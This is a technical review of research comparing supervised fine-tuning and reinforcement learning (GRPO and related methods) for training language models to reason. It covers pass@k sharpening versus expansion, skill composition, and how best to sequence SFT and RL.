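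On full-sized datasets, SFT averaged 57.6 per cent on four out-of-distribution tests with unfamiliar kinds of pictures or descriptions, and GRPO averaged 59.5. SFT on only the medium-difficulty examples averaged 60.4, and SFT on the easy and medium ones averaged 61.1. (The paper prints 62.1, but the four scores average 61.1.) Filtering lowered the score on ordinary photographs by about two points, and unfiltered SFT did best there. But when the experimenters trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model instead of an adapter, GRPO scored 50.6 per cent on the artistic pictures, while SFT on medium examples scored 45.0.

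Hard examples produced much larger gradients than the others, as expected from the SFT weight $1-p$. Adding only 5 per cent of them lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

Chaudhry had predicted that a similar filter would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. The two results are compatible because the filters removed different data. In the image experiments, the dataset supplied a label even when the model could not predict it, so the filter removed labels that caused large weight updates. Rejection sampling never trains on prompts the model cannot solve, so curation mostly removed correct answers to a few very easy prompts.

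How GRPO treats prompts that the model never solves also seems to matter. Xiong and colleagues started from a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1, which makes every answer to such a prompt less likely. Dropping these prompts clearly improved training, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores these prompts. This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting each prompt's average reward also removes the gradient from these prompts, yet it did not improve the reward.

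### Learning from wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the RL signal. One run only raised the probability of correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. Both sampled from the current model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-attempt accuracy was:

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
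|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 6.1% | 41.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 11.6% | 62.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 10.0% | 60.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 10.3% | 61.7% |

A model can thus improve almost as much as with GRPO without being pushed towards a correct answer. With exact gradients and the plain objective, the two runs would be identical, because lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same as raising the total probability of correct ones.

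Reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones have different effects because training uses samples. Suppose a model can give two correct answers, A (probability 0.3) and B (0.2), and one wrong answer, C (0.5). If the model samples A and training reinforces it, the scores of A, B and C change in the proportions +0.7, −0.2 and −0.5, so B's score falls even though B is correct. If the model samples C and training penalises it, the proportions are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5, so the scores of both correct answers rise. Reinforcing only correct samples therefore tends to narrow the model to the correct answers it happened to sample, and Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained this way gave much less varied answers.

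Penalising a wrong answer shifts its probability to the answers that were already likely. This helps only if the correct answer is among them, as it often is for a model with strong mathematical pretraining. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models on a single problem, penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones. Training diverged and test accuracy fell sharply.

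Wrong answers can apparently also help when training makes them more likely, as in the SFT runs of Hou and colleagues. A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain mostly sound steps. Two language models judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 82 and 91 per cent of such solutions, in samples of 10,000. Replacing about a tenth of the wrong solutions with new correct ones did not improve general reasoning (43.4 against 43.7). *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites similar results, including a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random errors do.

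### Why the results differ

SFT equalled RL in one of these experiments and trailed it by about ten points in another. The source of the SFT answers accounts for much of the difference:

| Experiment | Source of the SFT answers | Training prompts | Test | SFT compared with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | mostly the finished RL model | about 17,000 | subjects other than mathematics | equal |
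| Xiong and colleagues (Qwen, with corrections) | the current model, every iteration | from a pool of 860,000 | mathematics | 0.2 points behind |
| Chaudhry, three rounds | the model after each round | 73 | the same kind of puzzle | 7.7 points behind |
| Chaudhry, one round | the base model | 73 to 100 | the same kind of puzzle | 8.4 to 10.9 points behind |

SFT does better the more its training answers come from a model that has already improved. However, only the last two rows come from a controlled comparison. The experiments also differ in scale and in how they test the model. Repeating a hundred prompts many times gives the model more chance to memorise particular answers. An average over twelve subjects can hide differences in the skill that training targeted, and a test on one kind of puzzle cannot measure transfer to other subjects.

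The results are consistent with the idea that repeated sampling and checking finds better answers, and that the SFT loss is often good enough to learn them. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, GRPO added little beyond fresh correct answers. In Chaudhry's experiments, what it added could account for anything up to the remaining 70 per cent of the gap. The share is unclear because GRPO also used wrong answers, far more frequent sampling, a higher learning rate and more rollouts.

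### What each method costs

Equal rollouts do not mean equal costs. In Chaudhry's comparison on the mixed prompts, the budgets were:

| | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts sampled | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Different answers used for training | 7,961 | 19,200 |
| Training tokens | 15.9 million | 23.0 million |
| Updates | 1,992 | 300 |
| GPU-hours for the training run | 7.0 | 27.1 |
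| Problems with a known answer | 100 | 100 |

GRPO learned more per update and per rollout but took longer. The GPU-hour totals exaggerate the difference in time, because they include GRPO's sampling but omit the initial sampling shared by all the rejection-sampling runs. They also omit 22 GPU-hours spent on discarded settings. More training tokens would probably not have let rejection-sampling fine-tuning match GRPO, since on the easy prompts it used almost four times as many and still scored 8.4 points lower.

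In the image experiments, filtered SFT and GRPO sampled the same number of answers per example, but filtered SFT took a fifth to a third as long as GRPO, including the filtering. It trained on one short label per example, while GRPO trained on eight sampled answers.

In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the SFT runs that matched RL used more compute than RL, because they needed the RL run first and then further sampling from its model. Even for the smaller dataset, which had one answer per problem, the RL-trained model attempted about 2,900 problems 128 times each without solving them. These failed attempts alone took about 370,000 rollouts, over two and a half times as many as the whole RL run. Such a dataset saves compute only if developers reuse it, for example to train several models.

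When a model writes the SFT answers, SFT and RL need almost the same amount of human labelling. Rejection sampling and RL both need a final answer for each problem and a program to check it, and neither needs a person to write out a solution.

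## Better odds on known problems or new problems solved

Training can raise accuracy by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally (sharpening) or by letting it solve problems it could not solve before (expansion). Researchers distinguish the two by comparing pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, before and after training. Sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@$k$ flat or lower at large $k$, while expansion raises both.

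### Two problems, before and after

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. After RL, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and the second in none. Averaging $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance of at least one success, over the two problems gives:

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
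| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 4 | 11% | 50% |
| 16 | 35% | 50% |
| 64 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The untrained model overtakes the trained one at 28 attempts. If the second problem had kept its pass rate of 1 per cent, the trained model would have led at every $k$, and the two curves would have converged as $k$ grew. A crossing therefore shows that training made at least one problem harder for the model.

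This can happen because a problem with a 1 per cent pass rate rarely produces a reward, so changes in its pass rate depend largely on updates made for other problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that, in a run on GSM8K, GRPO pushed the pass rates of individual training prompts towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them more spread out.

### Where base models overtake RL-trained ones

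In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

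On AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

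| GRPO updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss after 150 updates is about seven problems, too few to mean much. After 450 updates it is more than 40 problems. By then, accuracy on the training problems had reached 42.5 per cent, well above the test score, so the model was probably also learning those particular problems.

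The RL-trained model's less varied answers explain only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still trailed at large $k$. Chaudhry's GRPO models likewise had a slightly lower pass@64 than their base model. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL-trained models had a clear lead up to 64 attempts, but that this lead narrowed towards 256. This suggests that RL mostly made facts the model already knew easier to retrieve.

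### Answers from a stronger model

SFT had a different effect when the answers came from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. But this isn't a fair comparison with RL, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained methods that the smaller model might never have found.

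Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, used the same base model and the same dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems for both methods. The RL method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The results, in per cent, include:

| Test | SFT, pass@1 | RL, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | SFT, pass@256 | RL, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 36.0 | 40.8 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 78.2 | 85.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
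| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |

On Minerva and MATH, SFT overtook RL at 16 attempts per problem. RL expanded coverage on the two AIME exams, but by only one problem on one and two on the other. SFT also lost some problems that the base model could solve. On a set of olympiad problems, SFT gained 49 and lost 25, while RL gained 25 and lost 61.

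Even a few outside solutions may help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated short SFT stages with GRPO for three rounds. Each SFT stage used a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems, half of which the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. They also controlled the difficulty of the RL problems, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain.

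### Longer training

The ProRL project (2025) argued that RL does expand a model's abilities if it runs for long enough. The project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its training method skipped uninformative prompts, added a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference model to keep the model exploring.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested the ProRL models with up to 8,192 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, the second version solved 48 that its starting model had not, only nine of them in mathematics, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

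Results varied by puzzle. In a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including one that transforms rows of digits, ProRL still scored higher at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and learned the expected answer format. Wu and colleagues corrected for many formatting differences but still list better formatting as one possible source of such gains.

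### New skills from old ones

They also suggest that RL can expand the range of problems a model solves by sharpening individual steps, making each more reliable. Suppose a solution needs ten independent steps, and the model gets each right 40 per cent of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is only 10 per cent. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem in 35 per cent of attempts, and its pass@16 is 99.9 per cent.

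Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition with invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned each function separately, then was trained with RL to predict the result of applying one function after another. It could then handle unseen combinations, including longer ones. Neither next-token training on the same data nor RL on single functions taught it to do this. Yuan and colleagues argue that negative pass@k results come from tasks on which the base model already does well, which leaves little room for RL to expand what it can solve.

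Other experiments also found that RL problems need to require composition for models to learn it. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures such as search trees. RL on single operations barely helped with sequences of operations, whereas RL on sequences also improved single operations. SFT on program-written solutions worked well at the trained lengths, but its performance dropped sharply on longer problems, where RL held up better.

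*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second depended on the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7 per cent on three-part problems after RL on the joined problems, compared with 46.4 per cent after RL on the original ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL-trained models in Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and build formulas with unfamiliar structures.

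*Select and Improve* found a stricter limit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic on 11 arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the start. SFT taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forwards, backwards or both, on problems with two to five steps. RL then used problems with six to nine steps. The single-attempt accuracy on these longer problems was:

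| Methods taught by SFT | Value to find | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | Result | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forwards | Start | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards | Result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backwards | Start | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Result | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Start | 27.1% | 94.1% |

RL improved the methods a model already had and taught it when to use each one, but it never produced a missing method. RL on problems with two to five steps did not improve the single-method models, so harder training problems were necessary.

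The same paper tested chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If SFT had included two-part chains, RL extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts. Without two-part chains in SFT, RL brought no improvement, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. This may be because Yuan and colleagues included simple compositions in RL training, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts, for which sound solutions would be rarer.

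The strongest evidence for new procedures comes from a task where researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on simple rules for rewriting symbols and then rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved results early and then levelled off, because the model also learned many invalid shortcuts. When Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO to simplify logic circuits, it found, within 16 attempts, valid short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

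### RL on unfinished models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether sharpening depends on what happens before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL or SFT to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs from early checkpoints failed. RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32, which RL then lowered slightly.

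Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes largely from the earlier SFT stage, in which the model has already seen solutions to the same problems. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in mathematics, and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones. The results are compatible because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts and started from much weaker models. In the example with two problems, a test that stopped at 16 attempts would also have shown a gain.

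SFT also did better with more varied data. It roughly matched direct RL at pass@32 when trained on one solution per problem, and did better than RL when trained on about 23. Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not its gain from RL.

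### Guesses, rare successes and small tests

Allowing many attempts can reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve 64 per cent of problems within 1,024 attempts and nearly all within 8,192. On AIME 2024, the first ProRL model scored 83.3 per cent with 8,192 attempts, while its starting model scored 93.3 per cent. Part of that gap could come from the starting model's more varied guesses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task has only 11 possible answers, so 64 random guesses almost always include the right one, and the scores near 11 per cent in the table are close to chance.

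To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The base model also overtook the RL-trained one in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing therefore does not explain the whole pattern, but few of these checks covered very large $k$.

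A model can fail a problem thousands of times and still be able to solve it, so pass@k is noisy for problems that the model rarely solves. If a model's pass rate on a problem is exactly 1 in 8,192 and it is tested twice with 8,192 attempts each time, then almost half the time it would solve the problem in only one of the two tests. This noise should add gains and losses equally, so it does not explain why ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48. It matters more on small tests. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening decisive, but the reported fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

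### Importing an answer or finding one

SFT can train on a solution that the model would almost never write, whereas RL has to sample a success first, so in theory RL needs more sampling when the model is less likely to succeed at the start. SFT has this advantage because its answers can come from outside the model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss but trains on the model's own successful samples, so it also has to sample a success first.

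RL can still teach a model to solve hard problems by starting with easier ones, and it needs only a way to check answers. When nobody has solved a problem, there is no worked solution to train on, but a model can still find one if a program can check it.

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the RL runs lasted only a few hundred updates. The leading laboratories train larger models with far more computation, which gives RL more chances to find and reinforce rare successes. The losses at large $k$ are therefore evidence about particular training recipes and don't establish a limit on what RL can teach. Bansal and colleagues describe testing their findings at that scale as essential future work.

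## Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement fine-tuning

Developers who have both worked solutions and a checker usually run SFT first and RL second. SFT trains the model on solutions it would rarely sample, which raises its pass rate until attempts at the same prompt get different rewards. Without these differences, the model can't learn from RL. RL then trains the model on its own mistakes, which the worked solutions never contain.

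### How little SFT is enough

Early evidence comes from experiments on small models by Razin and colleagues in 2023. On NarrativeQA, where RL alone had barely raised the reward, they shortened the SFT stage that preceded RL. SFT on 1 per cent of the labelled inputs, with 40 per cent of the usual steps, let RL reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full SFT. RL raised the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after SFT as it did without it, depending on the length of the SFT stage. Because so few examples can teach the model little about the passages, they probably taught it to answer the question instead of continuing the text.

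A model that lacks the knowledge for a task may need more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 46,000 mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model then started RL with a training reward of about 60 per cent. Two methods that skipped the separate SFT stage started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps.

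In these experiments, the RL stage could be short. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.2 per cent on six mathematics tests after SFT, 55.6 after 50 steps of RL at a raised learning rate, and 57.0 after 500 steps at the usual rate.

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) recommends stopping SFT when the model's answers are most varied rather than when its score is highest. Models stopped at that point did better after RL. According to the paper, this is because SFT pulls the model too far from the base model's distribution even before ordinary overfitting begins.

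The exact split of a labelling budget between supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning seems to matter less. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits performed within a few per cent of the best one. The range was wider for larger models, and experiments on small models were good enough to estimate it for large ones.

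### Why the best SFT score can mislead

Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. Model A has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With groups of eight attempts per prompt, GRPO gets a gradient from 99 per cent of prompts with model A and from none with model B. Pass@64 is about 100 per cent for A but 50 per cent for B.

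Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested which measurements after SFT predict the result after RL. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, varying either the length of SFT and the number of examples, or the choice of examples. In one set of Llama-3-8B runs, the SFT score explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the final score. The rank correlations with the final score were:

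| Measured after SFT | Llama-3-8B, length and amount vary | Mistral-NeMo-12B, length and amount vary | Llama-3-8B, examples vary | Mistral-NeMo-12B, examples vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Eight passes over the same data gave a better SFT score than two passes but a worse result after RL. In most experiments, however, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but often gave a worse result after RL.

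The tables leave out Qwen3-4B-Base, whose final scores hardly varied. SFT raised its score well above the base model's, but more SFT examples did not improve its final result, and more passes over the data lowered it. For each model, Kang and colleagues reported the best result from several RL runs and checkpoints, which may hide some of the variation between runs.

Smaller reports have similar results. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a project on the mathematics of wireless signals, the held-out loss fell to 0.684 during SFT and then rose to about 0.71. RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than RL from an earlier one. *PriFT* found that before RL, a model trained with DFT, the loss that gives less weight to unlikely tokens, was better than one trained with SFT, but it improved less with RL, especially at pass@16.

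*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the source of the examples. SFT trains the model on steps it would seldom reach in its own rollouts, so RL makes little use of them. The paper reweights the SFT loss to correct for this mismatch and reports gains after RL of up to 30 points in pass@8 on AIME 2025, equivalent to nine of the exam's 30 problems.

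### Losing the ability to keep learning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, gave EvoLM-4B either 2 or an extreme 32 passes of SFT on mathematical solutions, then ran the same RL on both versions. The model's pretraining data excluded the test problems. The version trained for 32 passes scored slightly higher on average before RL (10.0 per cent against 9.1) but lower after it (14.9 against 17.0).

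The over-trained model was almost certain of each token, with an average entropy per token of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes. On a set of MATH problems, it scored slightly higher than the two-pass model with one attempt (15.8 against 15.2 per cent) but lower with several (27.0 against 30.5 per cent), so using a test like that of Kang and colleagues would have led to the right choice of checkpoint.

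During RL, the over-trained model had larger gradients, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning RL can no longer reshape the model effectively. The weights may have moved less because successive gradients conflicted, which shrinks Adam's steps.

Averaging the over-trained weights equally with the base model's was alone enough to bring the score after RL back to 17.0 per cent. The full method also resets the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. It lowered the score before RL to 5.4 per cent but raised the score after RL to 17.5 per cent, the best of the four.

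Few developers would run 32 passes at a constant learning rate, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to ordinary training. Results with Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks were also mixed. After RL, the over-trained model scored lower on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3 per cent) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1 per cent).

### What SFT loses and RL restores

Long SFT can also damage performance under unfamiliar rules. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the text version of Chu and colleagues' card game, in which the face cards change value between training and test. They tested checkpoints throughout SFT instead of only at the end. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early, then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

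A follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern after SFT and RL on general mathematics problems, using six tests of other skills such as science and instruction following. The scores in per cent were:

| Model and test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, new card values | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
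| Qwen2.5-7B, new card values | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, six other tests | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

RL recovered three quarters of Llama's loss in the card game (the paper reports 85 per cent) and nearly all of Qwen's. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands. If that was its size, Qwen would have lost and regained only six hands, too few to mean much. Llama would have lost 20, which is harder to attribute to chance.

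The averages on the other tests hide differences between skills. For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT lowered the instruction-following score from 61.4 to 52.1 per cent, and RL barely changed it (52.3). On two broad knowledge tests, the model scored higher after RL than the best SFT checkpoint did. The "recovery" in the averages is therefore only partly a return of abilities lost during SFT.

RL restored the card-game accuracy only from a middle range of SFT checkpoints, where the model solved about 40 to 80 per cent of hands under the training rule. It did not work from earlier checkpoints because they earned too few rewards, or from later ones because their rewards varied too little. Within this range RL rarely beat the best SFT checkpoint. That comparison favours SFT, because Jin, Luan and colleagues picked the best of many checkpoints by its score on the new rule. A developer who could not test on the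 new rule could not identify that checkpoint, since the loss on ordinary test hands was still falling.

Both papers look for the cause in the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions (the singular vectors) and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction (the singular values). Fine-tuning hardly changed the strengths. Putting the old strengths back into a trained model had almost no effect, whereas putting the old directions back changed its accuracy a great deal.

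This is less informative than it looks. If the singular values barely change, restoring all the old singular vectors nearly restores the old matrix, so the old behaviour has to return. Almost any small update would also produce this pattern, because only $n$ of the $n^2$ independent ways to change an $n \times n$ matrix alter its singular values to first order.

Restoring the directions in only the first ten and last five layers recovered Llama's accuracy under the new rule but barely changed Qwen's. SFT and RL rotated the directions by almost the same angles, so the amount of rotation cannot explain why SFT lost accuracy and RL regained it.

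### Mixing the two in one stage

One alternative to a long SFT stage is to use demonstrations only where RL needs them. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReLIFT, which alternates between RL and SFT. It runs RL, collects the hardest problems, applies SFT to expert solutions for those, and returns to RL. HPT (Lv and colleagues, 2025) chooses between the two for each prompt, using the SFT loss if every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise.

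*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines SFT and RL losses in every batch. It applies the SFT loss and an RL objective to expert solutions, and RL to the model's own rollouts. The weights on these losses depend on the model's entropy. Fu, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 59.1 per cent on five mathematics tests, 9.0 points above RL without demonstrations.

Many papers on such methods also reported beating SFT followed by RL, but Limozin and colleagues found that faulty software had weakened the SFT they compared against. Training programs split a batch into parts and add up their gradients. When DeepSpeed, a widely used library, kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory, it used only the gradient of the first part, so with eight parts, SFT would have ignored seven eighths of each batch. Another error gave too much weight to tokens in parts of the batch that contained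 few tokens. Fixing both errors raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent on one set of tests. SRFT's comparison had a different weakness, an SFT learning rate ten times lower than usual.

With sound SFT, the averages in per cent were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
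| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The mixed methods do worst with Llama, whose pretraining included less mathematics, so its early rollouts receive almost no reward. SFT followed by 50 steps of RL also took less than half the compute of ReLIFT.

The HPT and SRFT figures come from their developers, who used a simpler prompt for Llama. Limozin and colleagues ran ReLIFT only once. SRFT still has the best score outside mathematics. None of the experiments in this comparison applied a mixed method after a proper SFT stage, where it might still help.

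### Choosing by pass rate and data

Jiang and colleagues' general rule is that SFT is essential when a model doesn't know the task or samples too few correct answers. The table applies this rule to three starting pass rates. "Expert answers only" means that no program can judge a new answer. If expert solutions end in a number, a program can check new answers against it.

| Starting pass rate | Groups of eight with mixed results | Expert answers only | Checker only | Both |
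|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | SFT with the ordinary loss | RL with easier problems mixed in | SFT, then RL |
| 10% | 57% | SFT for several passes | RL | SFT up to a middling pass rate, then RL |
| 70% | 94% | RL with a similarity reward | RL | RL, with SFT only on unsolved problems |

The second column is for the case where every prompt has the same pass rate. An average of 10 per cent could also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so pass@64 is worth measuring first.

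At 0.1 per cent, the ordinary SFT loss is the safer choice if expert answers are available. Qwen2.5-7B learned the letter puzzles in *Beyond Log Likelihood* with this loss but not with the DFT-like one. If only a checker is available, the best guide is Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, where RL succeeded only after they added easier graphs of the right kind. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) suggests another option, a loss between expected reward and log-likelihood, which may start a model without SFT but requires known final answers. If both expert answers and a checker are available, the Llama results above favour SFT followed by RL.

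A model that starts with a score of 10 per cent can improve a lot through SFT alone. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, eight passes over long solutions more than quadrupled a model's score on competition mathematics from a similar starting point. RL can also be applied without SFT first, as when Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO alone. When SFT is followed by RL, the range of 40 to 80 per cent from Jin, Luan and colleagues is a reasonable target for the SFT stage, though it comes mainly from one card game. Kang and colleagues' results support using pass@64 to choose among the SFT checkpoints.

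SFT on expert answers can harm a model if their style differs from its own. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) instead rewards the model's own answers for being close in meaning to the expert's, as measured by a separate network. With one training dataset, Qwen2.5-7B won 21.0 per cent of comparisons on open-ended instructions after SFT, 26.3 per cent after training with the similarity reward, and 30.7 per cent after SFT followed by the similarity reward. With another dataset, SFT lowered the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 56.4 to 48.9 per cent, while the similarity reward, using the larger of two networks, raised it to 57.9. The similarity reward is poorly suited to tasks where a single wrong digit makes an answer wrong.

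A model that scores 70 per cent can go straight to RL if a checker is available. Chaudhry's base model started at about that level and improved with GRPO. If expert solutions are also available, one reason not to train on all of them is that Qwen3 declined with longer SFT in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Cai and colleagues offer a closer guide, as they used short SFT stages on a few problems, half of which the model had never solved.
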